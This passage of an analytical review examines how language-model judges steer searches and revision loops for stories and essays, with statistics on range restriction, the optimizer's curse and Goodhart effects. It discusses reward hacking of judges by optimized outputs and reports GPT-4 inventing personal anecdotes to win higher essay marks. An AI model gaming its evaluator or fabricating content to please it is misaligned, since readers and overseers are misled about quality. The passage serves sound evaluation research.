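| Storium | 2.15 | 79.79 | 1.88 | 56.43 | 2.19 | 69.57 |

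The readers and the judge both rated StorySpark clearly highest on originality. This supports the judge's scores, since originality is where the search raised them most. StorySpark's overall lead over MoPS in the readers' ratings, 3.30 to 3.20, is too small to rely on with 20 premises each, particularly as Yang and colleagues report only the readers' averages and not how closely the four readers agreed.

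The judge and the readers disagreed about fascination, which the judge's instructions define as how strongly a premise makes you want to read the story. That is arguably the whole point of a premise. The judge ranked StorySpark first, but the readers ranked it third of four, behind MoPS and the one-line ideas from Reddit. Yang and colleagues mention the reversal with MoPS but not the one with the Reddit ideas. The differences are again small, and a different 20 premises might well have changed the order, but there is no sign that readers found the evolved premises more gripping.

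An example from the paper suggests how a reader could find a premise original and still not want to read on. A court musician confronts her student, a deaf warlord who once broke her hands, with a zither that fires razor-edged strings. She discovers that a lost melody consists of silences that map his guilt, and joins him in a "harmonic silence" that heals the land. The premise is one sentence of about 90 words, and the search chose each part by scoring it against alternatives.

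The judge's scoring rule also exaggerates one of the gaps in the table. Under this rule, the judge must give an originality score of 0 to anything that isn't a complete premise, and a one-line idea from Reddit often isn't. This lowers the WritingPrompts average for originality and therefore its overall score. The readers, who rated the criteria separately, ranked WritingPrompts above Storium overall, while the judge ranked it below.

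Yang and colleagues left out the most important comparison when they didn't show readers any premises from CPX, the closest rival to StorySpark by the judge's scores. Like CPX, the strongest competitor in the QDAIF study was a fixed prompt with a few good examples, and readers liked its texts at least as much as those from the search. Nobody has yet tested whether people prefer StorySpark's premises to those the same model writes after seeing some good ones. Yang and colleagues also had a fixed program expand 100 premises per method into full stories. StorySpark's stories scored highest, but only language models read them.

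### Replacing a vague goal with a checklist

If trouble starts when a judge answers a vague question such as whether a story is good, one could stop asking vague questions. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, take this route with a system called MADE. A language model first breaks the user's request into requirements that a judge can answer with yes or no. For a chart, these might be whether it is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. With *k* requirements, and *v*ᵢ equal to 1 if a candidate meets requirement *i* and 0 if it doesn't, the fitness is

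*g* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ) / *k*

A candidate that meets seven of ten requirements has a fitness of 0.7. MADE keeps a population of only four candidates, uses the better half as parents, and passes the judge's written comments to the model that revises the candidates. Three rounds are enough for large gains in fitness. In the text tasks, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano wrote the candidates and the larger GPT-4o judged them.

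It is less clear how much of the gain is real, because in two of the four tests the judge that guided the search also gave the final score. On BigGen, a set of reasoning, planning and similar tasks, the average rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. On MatPlotBench, where the system writes code for charts and the judge compares the result with a reference image, the average rose from 46.20 to 59.85 out of 100. On InfoBench, a test of following complicated instructions, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 72 to 95 percent on the hard items, but Zhao and colleagues don't state who checked them. None of the tests included human evaluation. As evidence that the judge is reliable, they report that its scores are consistent, with intraclass correlations around 0.9 when they added noise to the charts or randomness to the judge, but this doesn't show whether a person would agree with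 those scores.

In the fourth test, on building software, three rounds of evolution raised the share of requirements met from 48 to 62 percent, while the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.64 to 1.82 percent. That drop may be a difference of one task, so it isn't evidence of harm, but there is also no sign that meeting more requirements produced more finished programs.

None of these tasks is creative writing, and it's doubtful how far the approach would carry over. A checklist can establish that a story has a spy, a politician and an ending. The opinion task in QDAIF in effect used a checklist with one item, relevance to the topic, and the search satisfied it almost perfectly with texts that readers found repetitive. A longer checklist would have caught the repetition, but only if somebody had thought to include it. It is hard to say what item would capture whatever makes a story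 worth reading.

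## Why agreement can fall among the highest-scoring works

Agreement between readers' ratings and a judge's scores can fall near the top of the scale for at least four reasons. The top works may have such similar scores that there is little variation left to correlate, which is called range restriction. The human ratings may be too noisy to reveal small differences. An extreme score is usually partly due to luck, so readers will tend to rate the work less extremely. This is regression toward the mean, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse when it results from picking the option with the best estimate. Finally, the search may have found works that exploit the judge's errors, which is called reward hacking. All four can produce a low correlation among the top works, but only reward hacking means that a longer search may return worse works.

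### A sound judge with a correlation of 0.27

Suppose a judge scores a very large number of stories, and a large panel of readers rates the same stories. Put both sets of scores on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let them be jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6. A story's human rating *H* is then related to its judge score *J* by

*H* = 0.6*J* + 0.8*E*

where *E* stands for everything readers respond to that the judge misses. It is normal, has a standard deviation of 1, and is unrelated to *J*. (The 0.8 is √(1 − 0.6²), which keeps the standard deviation of *H* at 1.) This judge has no blind spots for a search to exploit. It is merely imprecise, and equally so at every level.

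A search keeps the 5 percent of stories with the highest judge scores, which are those above 1.645. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The average judge score above a cutoff is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by the share of stories above it. Here that is 0.1031 / 0.05 = 2.06.
2. Since *E* averages zero whatever the judge score, the average human rating of these stories is 0.6 × 2.06 = 1.24.
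3. The variance of the judge scores above the cutoff is 1 + 1.645 × 2.063 − 2.063² = 0.138, so their standard deviation has fallen from 1 to 0.37.
4. The variance of the human ratings is 0.36 × 0.138 + 0.64 = 0.69, so their standard deviation has fallen only to 0.83.
5. The correlation among the kept stories is 0.6 × 0.37 / 0.83 = 0.27.
6. The difference in human rating between a kept story and a typical one averages 1.24 and has a variance of 0.69 + 1 = 1.69, or a standard deviation of 1.30. The kept story is better whenever the difference is above zero, which happens about 83 percent of the time, because 1.24 / 1.30 = 0.95 and 83 percent of a normal distribution lies above −0.95.

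The same steps for other cutoffs give this table.

| Stories kept | Correlation among them | Average human rating | Chance of beating a typical story |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Top half | 0.41 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Top 20% | 0.33 | 0.84 | 74% |
| Top 5% | 0.27 | 1.24 | 83% |
| Top 1% | 0.23 | 1.60 | 89% |

Further down the table, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings falls while the stories get better. Someone who looked only at the correlations would conclude that the judge fails in the lower rows, even though it helps most there.

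A standard correction, which RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection* page sets out for users of the statistics language R, runs the calculation backwards. If *r* and *s* are the correlation and the standard deviation of the judge scores among the kept works, and *S* is the standard deviation among all works, the full correlation is

*R* = *rS* / (*s*√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*S*²/*s*²))

The formula gives 0.6 for inputs of 0.27, 0.37 and 1. But it assumes that the relationship is the same at the top as everywhere else, so a researcher who has only elites can't use it to test that assumption.

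Scores can also bunch together without any selection. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, both the judge and the 16 experts gave nearly everything close to full marks. The judge was within one point of the experts' average in most cases, but the scores varied so little that they gave little basis for ranking. The average correlation between the experts' scores was only 0.158.

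### Noise in the ratings

The panel in the example was large enough for its members' individual differences to cancel out, but real studies have only a few readers per work. Suppose individual readers' ratings correlate with each other at 0.40, close to the figure for images in the study by Morabito and colleagues. With the same judge and stories, the judge's correlation with a single reader is then 0.6 × √0.40 = 0.38 over all the stories, and 0.15 within the top 5 percent.

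Readers also agree less with each other about elites, because elites differ less in quality while each reader's peculiarities are just as large. In the example, the correlation between two readers falls from 0.40 to about 0.31. The judge's correlation with readers falls much more, because the search selected works by the judge's score and not by theirs. Reporting how well readers agree within the top band is useful, because a figure from the whole range will make the judge look worse than it is.

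The judge can be noisy too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when judges scored each response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale, where small inconsistencies can change the order. A search that scores each work once will therefore keep some works because they happened to get a higher score than the judge usually gives them. Scoring the elites again takes little compute and shows how many there are, but it can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time.

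### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is correct on average, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate. If the options are equally valuable and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten.

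Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these figures and gives a short proof that also covers unequal options. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the truly best option. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. Which option is B doesn't depend on the estimates, so the error in B's estimate averages zero. A's average overestimate therefore can't be negative.

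The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in true quality, but the reduction is smaller than Smith and Winkler first reported. They later corrected an error in their simulation, which raised the expected disappointment for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The curse is also weaker when the errors are correlated. If a judge overrates every sonnet by the same amount, choosing among sonnets doesn't select for that error.

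In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the story the judge scores highest out of 10 has an average judge score of 1.54 and an average human rating of 0.92. The figures are 2.51 and 1.50 for the top story out of 100, and 3.24 and 1.94 for the top story out of 1,000. The gap between the judge's score and the human rating grows from 0.62 to 1.30, but this is not evidence of reward hacking, because the human rating of the top story also rises.

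Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine an estimate with what one expected beforehand. Here that means multiplying the judge's standardized score by 0.6. This gives a realistic forecast of readers' ratings but leaves the order of the stories unchanged, so the search would keep the same ones. The order would change only if the judge were known to be less reliable for some kinds of story than for others.

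### Exploiting the judge's errors

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes several ways this can happen. The optimizer's curse is a case of *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for a measure also selects for its noise. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the best player is not the tallest. Under regressional Goodhart alone, the option with the highest score still has the highest expected quality.

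*Extremal* Goodhart differs in that works with extreme scores may be unlike the ordinary works used to check the measure. A pituitary disorder made Robert Wadlow the tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, and he needed leg braces to walk. At that height, the usual positive relationship between height and basketball ability reverses. Garrabrant notes that this can't happen with jointly normal scores, so the example above, which uses such scores, can't show it.

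Garrabrant's *causal* Goodhart arises when someone changes a work to raise its score. If informative answers tend to be long, a judge may come to reward length, and padding an answer would then raise its score without making it more informative. Rewriting answers in response to the judge's criticism, as StorySpark does with its premises, could cause this problem, but choosing among existing answers doesn't.

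Adding a few bad texts to the example shows what extremal Goodhart does to a search. Suppose one candidate in 500 is a blurb that praises a story instead of telling one, and that the judge scores every blurb 3.5 while readers score it −1.5 (these figures are invented). The overall correlation between the judge and the readers drops only from 0.60 to 0.58, and a check on 100 typical candidates would contain no blurbs 82 percent of the time. The table shows what happens to the candidate with the highest judge score.

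| Candidates | Chance that the winner is a blurb | Winner's average human rating | The same without blurbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 18% | 0.98 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 69% | −0.36 | 1.94 |

With 1,000 candidates, readers would on average like the winner less than a story chosen at random. With 100, the winner's rating of 0.98 is still above the rating with 10, but already well below the predicted 1.50. Reward hacking can therefore appear as human ratings that are lower than the overall relationship predicts, or that fall as the judge's score rises. Range restriction and rater noise cause neither pattern on average, and the prediction already accounts for the optimizer's curse.

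The reasoning goes back at least to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with reward models, which are models trained on preference data to score texts. Because human ratings were expensive, a large reward model stood in for people, and smaller ones learned from its choices. Gao and colleagues then had a language model write up to 60,000 answers and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. As the number of answers *n* grew, the large model's score for the winner rose and then fell, following

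score = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

The constant α describes the early gains and β the later losses, and the score peaks at *d* = α/2β. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues pointed out that if the small model's errors were independent noise, and either normally distributed or tightly bounded, the large model's score would have kept rising, though more slowly than the small model's. Something else must therefore have caused the decline, and they thought the main cause was extremal Goodhart. The models are now very old and no person rated the winners, so the numbers are weak evidence about today's story judges, but the inference from a decline doesn't depend on those numbers.

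### Which errors survive a long search

More recent work makes the inference more exact. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* candidates and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality of candidates at quantile *u* of the judge's scores, so that *Q*(0.99) is the average quality of those that outscore 99 percent of the others. The average quality of the winner is

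*V*(*N*) = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) *N u*^(*N*−1) d*u*

The factor *Nu*^(*N*−1) is the probability density of the winner's quantile. This quantile moves toward 1 as *N* grows. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 percent of scores about half the time. A search with *N* candidates depends roughly on the top 1/*N* of the scores. The blurbs in the example make up 0.2 percent of candidates, so they hardly affect a search with 10 candidates but dominate one with 1,000.

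A larger *N* can make the winner worse only if the curve *Q* turns downward somewhere, so *Q* is what to estimate from human ratings when checking a judge. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't keep a larger *N* from making the winner worse, because only the order of the scores determines the winner, and squeezing the scale leaves that order unchanged.

Whether *Q* turns downward depends on how the judge's largest errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues show that if errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, the winner keeps improving as the number of candidates grows. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the winner's quality levels off above the average. If they are much more common, as in Student's *t* distribution, it eventually returns to that of a random candidate. If the judge's errors are largest for the worst works,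 even normally distributed errors are enough to make the winner worse than a random choice. In one simulation, this happened even though the judge ordered 83 percent of pairs correctly.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, simulated picking the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 candidates. The chosen candidate's true value kept rising with the number of candidates when the scoring errors were normally distributed, but never rose significantly above zero when the errors came from a Lévy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values.

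Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same thing as a race between the best-scoring good answer and the best-scoring bad one. Suppose a judge scores good stories 1.5 points higher than bad ones on average, but the bad stories' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the good stories' only 1. Given one of each, the judge prefers the good story 80 percent of the time. Among 10 of each, the highest good score averages 3.04 and the highest bad score 2.31. But among 10,000 of each, the averages are 5.35 and 5.78, and a bad story will usually win. For normal scores, Yano and colleagues estimate the number of candidates at which the two sides draw level as

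*n*\* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

This gives a rough estimate of 90 candidates here, but the two averages actually meet at about 900. A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs determines whether a small amount of selection helps, while the spread of its scores for bad works determines whether a large amount does.

### How often the top goes wrong in practice

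Gui and colleagues also tested how often this happens in practice, using 13 reward models on five sets of tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. They had 32 answers to each question and could check which were correct. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, the top eighth of answers by score was no worse than average. The six exceptions were all in programming.

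Ordinary accuracy at ranking answers predicted these problems almost as well as a measure taken from the top of the scale. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranking accuracy scored 0.972 at predicting where a limit on the number of candidates would help, and the top-of-scale measure scored 0.983, a difference within the margin of error. This suggests that agreement on typical works is informative about the highest-scoring ones. Still, 32 answers is a small search, and Gui and colleagues stress that results from one set of candidates can't show what would happen with a larger set. The tasks also weren't creative. A wrong program can look much like a right one, but it is an open question whether bad stories resemble good ones in the same way.

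In another of their experiments, a reward model scored up to 256 answers per mathematics problem. When it was given the question and the answer, it did best with 64 candidates and showed no reliable decline after that. When it was given only the answer, it did best with 4, and by 256 the share of top-scored answers that were correct had fallen by 6 percentage points. The missing question doesn't fully explain the fall, because replacing the question with a placeholder caused no reliable decline. The answer-only prompt also had a different format. A check on a judge may therefore not carry over to a search that prompts it differently.

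Training a writing model to earn high scores also makes the top of the scale matter more. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard result that ideal training multiplies the probability of each text by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the text's score and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. (This β is unrelated to Gao's.) Lowering β increases the optimization pressure, and errors among high-scoring texts then matter exponentially more than errors among low-scoring ones. The harm depends on which texts the judge misplaces. If the judge reverses the order of the top tenth but ranks everything else correctly, even unlimited pressure leads to a text better than 90 percent of the others, whereas a judge that puts blurbs at the top does far more harm.

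Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on general, medical and financial questions, scoring answers by weighted checklists. The checklists agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 66.2 percent of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3 percent of pairs of stronger ones. Ties counted as errors, so 40.3 percent is not necessarily worse than a coin toss. Accuracy should also fall somewhat when answers are close in quality. The sound judge in the normal example picks the better of two stories 70 percent of the time overall, but about 58 percent of the time within its top 5 percent.

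The training results are better evidence. In long runs with the original checklists, the model's results peaked early and then fell, both in GPT-4.1's comparisons and on separate medical and financial benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 refine the checklists by looking for differences between pairs of excellent answers. Agreement on stronger answers rose to between 46 and 49 percent, and the decline came much later with the checklists refined on many varied pairs. But GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklists and judged the comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the decline or the improvement human readers would have noticed.

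### A study that could find reward hacking

A blind comparison of elites with typical outputs can show whether the search improved anything. To predict the elites' human ratings from the overall relationship between fitness and human ratings, researchers also need works from the whole range of fitness, including candidates the search rejected, with extra works from the top. Some works written by people would provide an outside standard and may reveal that the judge favors machine prose.

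Each reader should see low-, middle- and top-ranked works, so that a harsh reader lowers all the averages equally. The researchers can then fit the relationship between the judge's ranking and the readers' ratings on the low and middle works, and check whether the top works are rated lower than that fit predicts. They should also check whether ratings decline within the top group. If readers rate from 1 to 5 and already give most good works a 5, ratings will level off for that reason alone. Asking readers to choose the better work in each pair avoids this problem.

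Oversampling the top can inflate the correlation across the whole sample. If half the stories in the normal example came from the judge's top 5 percent and half from its bottom 5 percent, the correlation would be 0.84 instead of 0.60. This is the reverse of range restriction, because the sampled scores are more spread out than the scores of all the stories. To estimate the overall correlation, researchers have to weight each work by the number of works it represents.

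The usual standard for sample size is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. For a correlation *r*, the number of works required is approximately

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(*r*))² + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For *r* = 0.27 this gives about 105 works, all of them from the top band. That figure assumes the large panel. With fewer readers the expected correlation is lower, as the next table shows for readers who correlate with each other at 0.40.

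| Readers per work | Expected correlation in the top 5% | Works needed | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 345 | 345 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 225 | 450 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 165 | 660 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 130 | 1,300 |
| Very many | 0.27 | 105 | – |

Adding readers makes each work's rating more accurate but doesn't make a small set of works more representative. At least about 105 works are needed however many readers rate each one, and a fixed number of ratings is better spread over more works. Some works still need a second reader, because otherwise nobody can tell how noisy the ratings are.

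A correlation also takes more works to test than a shortfall in the average rating, and it is less informative. With one reader per work, about 110 elites are enough to detect an average rating 0.4 standard deviations below the prediction, if the prediction itself is accurate. Testing the correlation takes about three times as many.

Pairwise choices need similar numbers. To tell a 60 percent preference for elites from an even split takes

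*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 194

independent pairs, each with its own two works and its own reader. Ten readers voting on each of 20 pairs also produce 200 votes, but votes on the same pair tend to agree. If they correlate at 0.3, the 200 votes are worth about 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 54 independent ones. An even split is also too low a bar. In the normal example, a single reader should prefer the elite to a typical story 72 percent of the time, so a result of 60 percent would show that the search had helped while also suggesting that something was wrong at the top.

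Elites from a single run often share ancestors, so they are not fully independent. If a feature that the judge overrates appears in one lineage, dozens of descendants may inherit it. Several shorter runs are therefore more informative than one long run with the same number of elites.

The way researchers choose the works can also lower agreement. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* simulates 1,000 applicants who have two unrelated test scores. Among the 20 percent with the highest total, the two scores correlate at −0.71, because an applicant with a low score on one test needed a high score on the other. Similarly, if an editor and a judge jointly choose the stories for a study, the judge's scores may fall as readers' ratings rise, even if the judge has no blind spot. A decline is evidence of reward hacking only if the judge alone chose the stories.

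### A band from 0.995 to 1

When a judge gives scores from 0 to 1 and a search ends with nearly everything above 0.995, range restriction makes a lack of correlation with human ratings inside that band unsurprising, however good the judge is. The band's average human rating is more informative, because range restriction doesn't lower it. Even with the optimizer's curse, that average should be higher than the average for the band below.

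However, the expected difference between neighboring bands is small. In the normal example, the top 5 percent of stories should have an average human rating 0.37 standard deviations above the next 5 percent. With 20 stories in each band and two readers per story, the top band would have the lower average by chance about one time in six. Chance could therefore explain the levelling-off that Bradley and colleagues found above 0.995 in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, though the low ratings of the highest-scoring opinion pieces are harder to explain that way.

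## Essays and stories revised to satisfy a judge

A judge can also guide the rewriting of a single text. It criticizes a draft, a writing model revises the draft in response, and the cycle repeats. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled experiment on such a loop, in which people rated every version. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, so the size of its effects is a poor guide to current systems. It is still useful because it compares the same judge with and without access to the earlier drafts.

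### One model as author and judge

Pan and colleagues started from 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications, in a collection dating from 2019. One model played both roles in the loop, under different instructions. Each round went as follows:

1. The judge reads the essay, writes criticism and suggestions, and gives marks out of 10 for style, depth, detail and conventions (grammar and punctuation), along with an overall score.
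2. The author receives the criticism and the marks and rewrites the essay.
3. The rewrite replaces the essay, whether or not it is better.

The loop ran for five rounds and could not stop early if a version was good. The judge was told to suggest improvements even to a good essay, and the author was told to make real changes instead of copying.

The author and the judge could each see either one or three previous rounds, giving four settings. Each setting used 23 essays, which produced 92 sequences per model and 920 rewritten essays in total. Pan and colleagues recruited 23 annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and first tested them on essays of known quality. All were native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching the humanities. Three annotators rated each essay on the same rubric as the judge. No annotator read two essays from the same sequence, so none could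 credit an essay for improving on its previous version. But they must have read several rewrites of the same original from different sequences, because the 2,760 ratings average 120 per person and there were only 23 originals.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off far above the annotators' scores, which stalled and fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the judge still overrated the essays, most clearly in the middle rounds, but the gap was smaller and the annotators' scores were rising by the end.

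For GPT-3.5, conventions (grammar and punctuation) was the only criterion on which the annotators' marks kept rising along with the judge's. On style, depth and detail, their marks either stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell in the last rounds. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), which used automatic metrics instead of human readers, similarly reports that models revising their own text made it more fluent and easier to understand, but no better in quality.

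Two of the sequences are printed in full and suggest what went wrong. One begins with a student's account of a choral speaking team whose members didn't turn up to practice. GPT-3.5 served as both judge and author. Its feedback called for deeper reflection, and three of its five rewrites added sentences about leadership to the ending. It also cut the student's closing joke, an offhand mention that the team had made the top three after all. The judge's average mark, which here includes a mark for originality, rose from 5.8 to 7.6 and then 8.6. The third rewrite repeats the second word for word, yet its marks fell from 9 to 7 for detail and from 9 to 8 for depth, so some of the change in marks within any one sequence is noise.

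In the other essay, on happiness, the judge's feedback called for personal anecdotes. GPT-4 invented a lonely semester at college, although the essay's writer was supposed to be applying to college, and later a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. After the third rewrite, the judge gave full marks on every criterion. The original opens with "Everyone longs to be happy", and the final version opens with "In the grand waltz of life". An annotator who read only one version could not have known that Lisa was made up, and so would not have marked the essay down for it either.

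### The same essays without their history

Pan and colleagues also scored the essays with an "offline judge", which used the same model and rubric but was given one essay at a time, without the earlier versions or the criticism. Its scores did not affect the rewriting. With GPT-3.5, the offline judge's scores stayed close to the annotators'.

The two judges differed only in what they knew about an essay's past, so that knowledge must have inflated the scores. Reward hacking usually works differently, since a text like the self-praising blurbs in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* should also get inflated scores from an offline judge.

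Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model, and so drift towards essays that both misjudge. The offline scores count against this as the main explanation, because the offline judge is also the same model and would share those blind spots. Another possibility is that the judge gives an essay credit for following its advice, such as a request for more reflection.

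Rewarding obedience doesn't explain all the results either. If the judge were only doing that, its scores should have risen whenever it could see its own earlier criticism, whatever the author could see. The gap between the judge and the annotators was clear when the author and judge both saw one previous round, and larger when both saw three. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of history can't be the explanation, because these mismatched settings contained more of it than the setting with one round each. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing the same history is what matters, and describe the pattern as counterintuitive. However, each setting has only 23 sequences, and a significant gap in one setting and an insignificant one in another don't establish that the two settings differ. The evidence that history inflated the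 scores is therefore much better than the evidence about which kind of history inflated them.

More recent judges also tend to score a text lower when told that an earlier version failed. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts, five of them creative writing, from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt presented the unchanged text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which was really a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Scores fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate dropped by 22 percentage points, and by 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Across all eight models, creative writing scores fell by 0.28 on average. In a test of remedies with one model on one scoring task, neither step-by-step reasoning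 nor a warning to disregard the extra information reduced the effect, though the warning improved accuracy in a separate experiment on classifying industry data.

The low previous scores lowered the judges' scores, whereas the judge's scores in the essay experiment rose, so this study confirms that history affects scores but not that it inflates them. It also gives no reason to think that stronger models are immune, since the least affected model was the small Llama 3.1 8B. *BiasScope* (2026) calls the general problem "refinement-aware bias" and attributes it partly to judges associating revision with quality, which would raise scores.

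Researchers still report scores from judges that have seen earlier drafts. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), a writer and an editor, both small language models, work on stories for young children, and the editor is given the earlier story and its own critique when it scores the new one. Over five rounds, the average score rose for all five editor models, from 65 to 89 out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B. The only human check was informal. Two professional story writers and a designer of the game looked at the stories and thought they had become more coherent. They may well be right, especially about the first revision, which brought the largest gain. But the scores come from the kind of judge that misled Pan and colleagues, and it would be easy to have a fresh copy of the editor score each story without the earlier story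 or critique.

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) uses an outside judge. GPT-5.5 revises scientific abstracts ten times, and for ten of the abstracts, Gemini 3.5 Flash compares the original with the first and tenth revisions. This avoids having a model grade its own work, but the judge is still a language model.

### A loop that readers liked

A loop of writing and criticism sometimes does please readers. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues, 2026), small open-weight models wrote children's stories illustrating Persian proverbs. A critic scored each draft and explained its faults, and an editor revised it. Readers in a blind preference study favored the revised drafts. The critic gave specific advice on whether the story conveyed the proverb's moral, the most common failing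 of the small models' first drafts.

Habibzadeh and colleagues used another judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare methods on a larger scale. They checked its ratings against those of three graduate students on 80 ordinary stories, half written by people and half by GPT-4.1. The figures below are intraclass correlations for averaged ratings. The last column is calculated from the first, assuming a fourth student would be as reliable as the other three.

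| Criterion | Three students | Gemini with their mean | Students and Gemini together | Expected with a fourth student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness to the proverb | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Creativity | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Overall | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Habibzadeh and colleagues cite the figures for the students and Gemini together, such as 0.83 for overall quality, as evidence of strong agreement. Those figures include the students' agreement with each other, and adding any competent rater should raise them. On creativity, adding Gemini lowered the figure from 0.83 to 0.79. Gemini was thus probably a weaker rater of creativity than a fourth student would have been, even on stories that no loop had revised to raise its scores.

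*LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which three model "writers" criticize one another's science fiction stories and revise their own, for three rounds. GPT-4o scored single drafts by Llama 3.2 3B at about 3.6 out of 5 on most criteria and the revised stories at about 4.0. Its scores for single drafts also varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, against 0.2 to 0.3 after revision. If nine drafts in ten scored 4 and the tenth scored 0, the mean would be 3.6 and the standard deviation 1.2, so revision may have mostly prevented failures and left the good stories no better. Nine students rated only the revised stories, so their ratings can't show whether revision helped. The blind comparison of drafts is better evidence because it includes the unrevised stories.

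### A reward model trained on writers' edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model to judge writing instead of using a general-purpose model. They trained it on 1,000 paragraphs of fiction and nonfiction that a language model had written and professional writers had then edited. The reward model learned to pick the edited version of each paragraph over the original and to predict each version's quality score, from 1 to 10.

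On a benchmark of existing preference data, mostly from experts, the reward model picked the better text 74 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-4o and 64 percent for OpenAI's o3. GPT-4o scored low largely because it preferred machine prose. Given a paragraph by a published *New Yorker* author and a language model's imitation, it chose the author's only 7.5 percent of the time. The reward model was right about nearly all of the *New Yorker* pairs, but about only 51 percent of the pairs judged by ordinary users of a chatbot website. It had therefore learned the taste of trained writers more than a general standard of quality.

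Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to choose among revisions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same two models, trained on the writers' edits, produced 20 revisions of each draft by marking weak phrases and replacing them. The researchers discarded any revision that scored below its draft, then kept the highest-scoring revision and another chosen at random from the rest. Nine professional writers, recruited through the mailing lists of leading creative writing programs, ranked the drafts and revisions by overall quality. Three writers ranked each set of one draft and two revisions, for a total of 300 rankings. The researchers don't report whether the writers knew how each version had been made.

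| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring revision | 1.58 |
| Random revision | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

The chosen revision's average rank of 1.58 out of three means it beat each of the other versions about 70 percent of the time. The random revision was only a little better than the draft, even though the researchers had already removed the lowest-scoring revisions. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing among the revisions rather than from revising itself.

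According to the abstract, experts preferred the selected writing 66 percent of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, 66 percent is how often the experts and the reward model agreed on which text was better, which is a slightly different measure. Agreement depended heavily on the difference between the two texts' scores. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual expert preferred the higher-scoring text 55 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement was 72 percent for differences above one point and 80 percent for differences above three.

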